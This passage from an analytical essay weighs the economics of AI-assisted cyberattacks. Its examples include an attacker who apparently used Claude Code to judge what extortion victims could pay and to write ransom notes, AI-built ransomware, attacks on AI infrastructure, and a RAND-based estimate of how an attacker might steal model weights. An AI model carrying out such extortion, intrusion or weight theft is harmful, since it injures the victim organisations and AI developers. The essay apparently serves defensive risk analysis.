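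The state-sponsored group in Anthropic's *Disrupting AI espionage* left more of the work to the model. AI did 80% to 90% of it, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. If each decision took ten minutes, people would have spent 40 minutes to an hour on each campaign, close to the hour assumed for the Cairn operator. But a state-sponsored group has people who know which decisions matter, and a beginner might spend the same hour on the wrong ones.

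AI's effect on q is the least certain. An agent can find a customer database in minutes, but it cannot make a buyer trust the seller or a victim pay. The amateur with stolen agents got a list of ways to make money, but his logs show no confirmed income.

A stronger example on the other side is a 2025 data extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations, in which the attacker used Claude Code for nearly every step, according to Help Net Security's *Agentic AI coding assistant helped attacker breach, extort 17 distinct organizations* (2025). Claude analysed the stolen financial records to decide how much each victim could pay, then wrote ransom notes tailored to the data. This could raise q and V, since a demand that a company can afford is more likely to succeed than a random figure. It also reduces m, because reading a company's accounts is slow work. The article gives no figure for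 how many victims paid.

Murray and colleagues also found signs that AI helps at the end of an attack. Their models divide attacks into 14 stages taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. AI helped most in three of them: getting in, running malicious code, and "impact", the stage in which an attacker damages or manipulates systems or data. But these results are mostly estimates by language models, and an attacker who succeeds at the impact stage may still not get paid. Encrypting a company's files puts pressure on it to pay, but the company may be able to restore them from a backup instead.

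### Why many possible attacks never pay

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research asked why so few internet users come to harm when so many have poor security. They argued that attackers leave many weaknesses unexploited because an attack on millions of people must be profitable on average, after counting the cost of failed attempts. For example, some accounts are protected by little more than a dog's name, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs more than the accounts are worth.

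In an invented version of their example, finding the name of one person's dog costs $10 of work, and the name opens one account in 1,000, with $2,000 in it. The average gain is $2, so the attacker loses $8 per person. The accounts are badly protected, but nobody can tell beforehand which one in 1,000 will open.

An agent could weaken this argument. If it finds each name for $0.50, the attacker makes $1.50 per person, and an attack that was unprofitable in 2011 becomes profitable without any change in the victims' security. The Cairn campaign suggests something similar has happened with websites. Its agents spent almost a day on each successful intrusion, which a person could not have done at 1,200 shops for $5,000.

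AI has less effect on another of Florêncio and Herley's arguments. *Is Everything We Know about Password Stealing Wrong?* (2012) argues that bank thieves are short of "mules", not stolen passwords. Banks can reverse transfers, so thieves need mules to receive the money and pass it on in a form the bank cannot recover. If mules are so scarce that attackers can empty only one in ten of the accounts they break into, the average gain in the example falls to $0.20, and the attack loses money again even at a cost of $0.50 per name.

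This second argument explains several of the cases better than the first. The FortiGate attacker got into more than 600 firewalls and the amateur into at least 14 companies, with no proven earnings. Both had more access than they are known to have used. In March, TeamPCP also seemed to have more opportunities than time to pursue them.

But the argument does not hold for stolen computing power. A mining pool automatically paid the ShadowRay attackers for the calculations their victims' machines performed, so they did not need a mule or a buyer. A stolen API key is nearly as convenient, since a reseller's customers can use it at once. In both cases q is much higher than for a folder of stolen contracts. AI systems are therefore more attractive to a small attacker than many ordinary business systems, even if the contracts would be worth more to the right buyer.

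### Speed, intensity and control

Profit is a poor measure of success for an attacker who wants to disrupt a service or secretly alter it. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer examines why states' cyber operations often achieve less than expected. Maschmeyer argues that covert operations face a trade-off between speed, intensity (how large the effects are) and control over those effects, so improving one tends to make the others worse. An attacker who hurries has less time to learn how the system works, and one who causes large effects is more likely to be discovered or to hit something unintended.

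His cases come from Russia's conflict with Ukraine. In 2015, after long preparation, hackers cut off electricity to part of Ukraine for several hours. The NotPetya malware of 2017 had far larger effects, but it spread to companies around the world that had nothing to do with the conflict.

Several attacks on AI systems fit this pattern. The AWS intruder became an administrator in eight minutes but was out of the account in less than two hours. The attacker behind the $60 model service spent nearly $1 million of a company's money in under eight hours, a rate the company was bound to notice soon. The second malicious version of LiteLLM reached more programs than the first, but the attackers lost control of it, and the crashes it caused led to its discovery.

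The ShadowRay attackers made the opposite trade-off. Their scripts were meant to leave about 40% of each cluster for the owner, and the campaign may have lasted 14 months. An attacker who altered Lilli's prompts would have had to be even more patient, because the change would have been useful only while consultants trusted the answers.

The theory fits theft less well. Someone who steals a database needs control for only a few minutes, and being noticed afterward doesn't undo the theft. TeamPCP was discovered within hours and still kept the credentials it had copied. Criminals also need less control than states do. A government may worry about hitting an ally's hospital or starting a war, while a thief loses nothing if a stranger's server crashes, unless the crash reveals the theft.

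Agents may also relax the trade-off. An operator can use agents to work slowly on hundreds of targets at once, so a campaign produces results quickly even though each intrusion takes a day. Agents help less with control, because they mistake failures for successes and keep detailed logs of the attack. A beginner who does not understand what an agent has done also cannot easily tell whether it is still hidden.

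### Could a weak attacker steal a model's weights?

The most serious lasting harm to an AI developer would be the theft of its best model's weights. The developer could not take the stolen copy back, and RAND notes that whoever has the weights can use the model without restrictions, given enough computing power and knowledge of how the model is built.

RAND did not estimate the chance that an amateur would complete such a theft. It asked experts to rate 38 methods that could bring an attacker closer to the weights, assuming a victim with only basic security (SL1). The scores in RAND's assessment correspond to these chances that a single operation succeeds:

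| Method | OC1 | OC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a known flaw that the victim has not patched | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Tricking an employee | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Using exposed credentials | 40–60% | 40–60% |
| Expanding access after getting in | 20–40% | 40–60% |
| Finding a less secure copy of sensitive data | 20–40% | 20–40% |
| Finding and exploiting an unknown flaw | up to 20% | 20–40% |
| Compromising code that the victim builds into its software | up to 20% | 20–40% |
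| Reconstructing the model from its answers | up to 20% | up to 20% |

A theft usually takes several of these steps. Suppose an attacker tricks an employee, expands the access and finds a poorly protected copy of the weights. With the midpoint of each range, the chances are:

OC1: 50% × 30% × 30% = 4.5%

OC2: 70% × 50% × 30% = 10.5%

This calculation is only an illustration. The result could be too low, because RAND's scores already partly account for the earlier steps an attack requires, and because an attacker can try other routes. It could also be too high, because the calculation leaves out copying the weights. A leading model's weights can take up terabytes, and sending one terabyte at 100 megabits per second takes about 22 hours, during which a defender might notice. A leading developer should also have much better security than the victim RAND assumed.

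The scores are old for this field. RAND last revised the report in June 2024, 22 months before AISI announced that an agent had completed the institute's simulated attack on a company for the first time. RAND marked seven methods as likely to change very rapidly, including tricking employees and cracking passwords. It did not mark exploiting known flaws or expanding access, though agents have since made some of their clearest progress in these two methods. The OC1 scores for both are probably too low now.

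The score for compromising suppliers may be too low as well. RAND's experts gave amateurs the lowest score for it, although their opinions on such attacks varied widely. The attack on Trivy needed only a GitHub account, a known technique and a project with a dangerous setting. But TeamPCP was more capable than an amateur, so its success is weak evidence of what amateurs can do.

In the recorded attacks, no small group has been proven to have stolen a leading model's weights. This includes attacks where the intruders reached stored models, as in ShadowRay, or a running copy of Mythos Preview.

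Insiders are a likelier source of leaked models. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing models from Meta and Mistral. Both reached the public through people who had been given access, without any break-in.

A weak attacker may also have little reason to steal a model's weights. They would need expensive machines to run a very large model, and someone who only wants an unmonitored model can wait for open-weight models to catch up. The incentive is stronger for a person who would publish the weights out of conviction or for fame, since publishing them requires no chips or buyer.

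Research know-how is easier to steal than model weights. Some of it fits into a short conversation or is visible on a screen, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, so a thief would not need 22 hours to send it. The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion downloaded four private code repositories within about a day and a half of first running commands there. A small attacker who did the same at an AI developer might not recognise the valuable parts, but could use a model to read the code.

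### How attackers who gain little can still do lasting harm

The profit model counts only what the attacker gains, and a victim's losses can be many times larger. If each of the 100 companies broken into in the Cairn campaign spent $20,000 on investigation and repairs, the campaign would cost them $2 million in total, even though the operator spent only $5,000 and perhaps earned nothing. The model is also a poor guide to who will attack, because beginners can misjudge their chances and some people attack for fun.

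Data theft causes harm that a good response cannot undo. A company can change its passwords, but it cannot make its employees' medical histories private again or make a competitor forget its plans. The thief also does not need to have a use for the data when stealing it. Keeping the files takes almost no money, and those that nobody had time to read in 2025 may become profitable when a cheaper model can search them for secrets, much as Claude searched financial records for the extortionist.

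An attacker who can't make use of access can pass it to someone who can. The person selling access to the Swedish shop for $500 didn't need a plan for using it. TeamPCP says it sells access too. This makes the distinction between an OC1 intruder and an OC3 syndicate less useful to defenders, because the syndicate can start where the amateur stopped. A company that finds an intruder who seems harmless therefore can't assume the next person to use the same entrance will be too.

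Attackers can also make money by selling tools, which leaves the buyers with the problem of making victims pay. Help Net Security reports, for example, that a person in Britain used Claude to develop, market and distribute ransomware.

Takedowns do not always last either. The ShadowRay attackers opened a new account within two hours of losing the old one. TechRadar's *Thousands of web pages abused by hackers to spread malware* describes a group whose setup was harder to take down. The group hacked more than 14,000 WordPress sites and stored part of its malware on a public blockchain, a shared record from which nobody can easily delete anything. Cleaning one site left the other sites and the stored code in place. The group was active from late 2023 until July 2025, when it stopped for unknown reasons. The article gives no sign that the group used AI, but a small attacker with AI agents could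 copy the method and find new sites with less effort.

Some attackers can keep their access by doing the job the victim hired them for. North Korean workers have used AI to invent identities, pass job interviews at foreign companies, and then do enough of the work to stay employed. They earn a salary through legitimate access, and Microsoft considers AI a way to sustain this for long periods at low cost. These workers have a state behind them, but a fraudster working alone could also use a chatbot to hold a job at an AI company's vendor. The login for such a job would be more useful than most logins attackers have stolen.

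Small losses also add up. Suppose 1,000 people each ran a campaign like the one against the online shops, and each hacked company spent only $2,000 on repairs:

1,000 operators × 100 companies × $2,000 = $200 million

The operators' tokens would cost $5 million in total. Each company's loss would be too small to attract much police attention, and many of the operators might give up after one unprofitable month. Others could replace them, because beginners considering an attack see how cheap it is to start and rarely hear from those who earned nothing.
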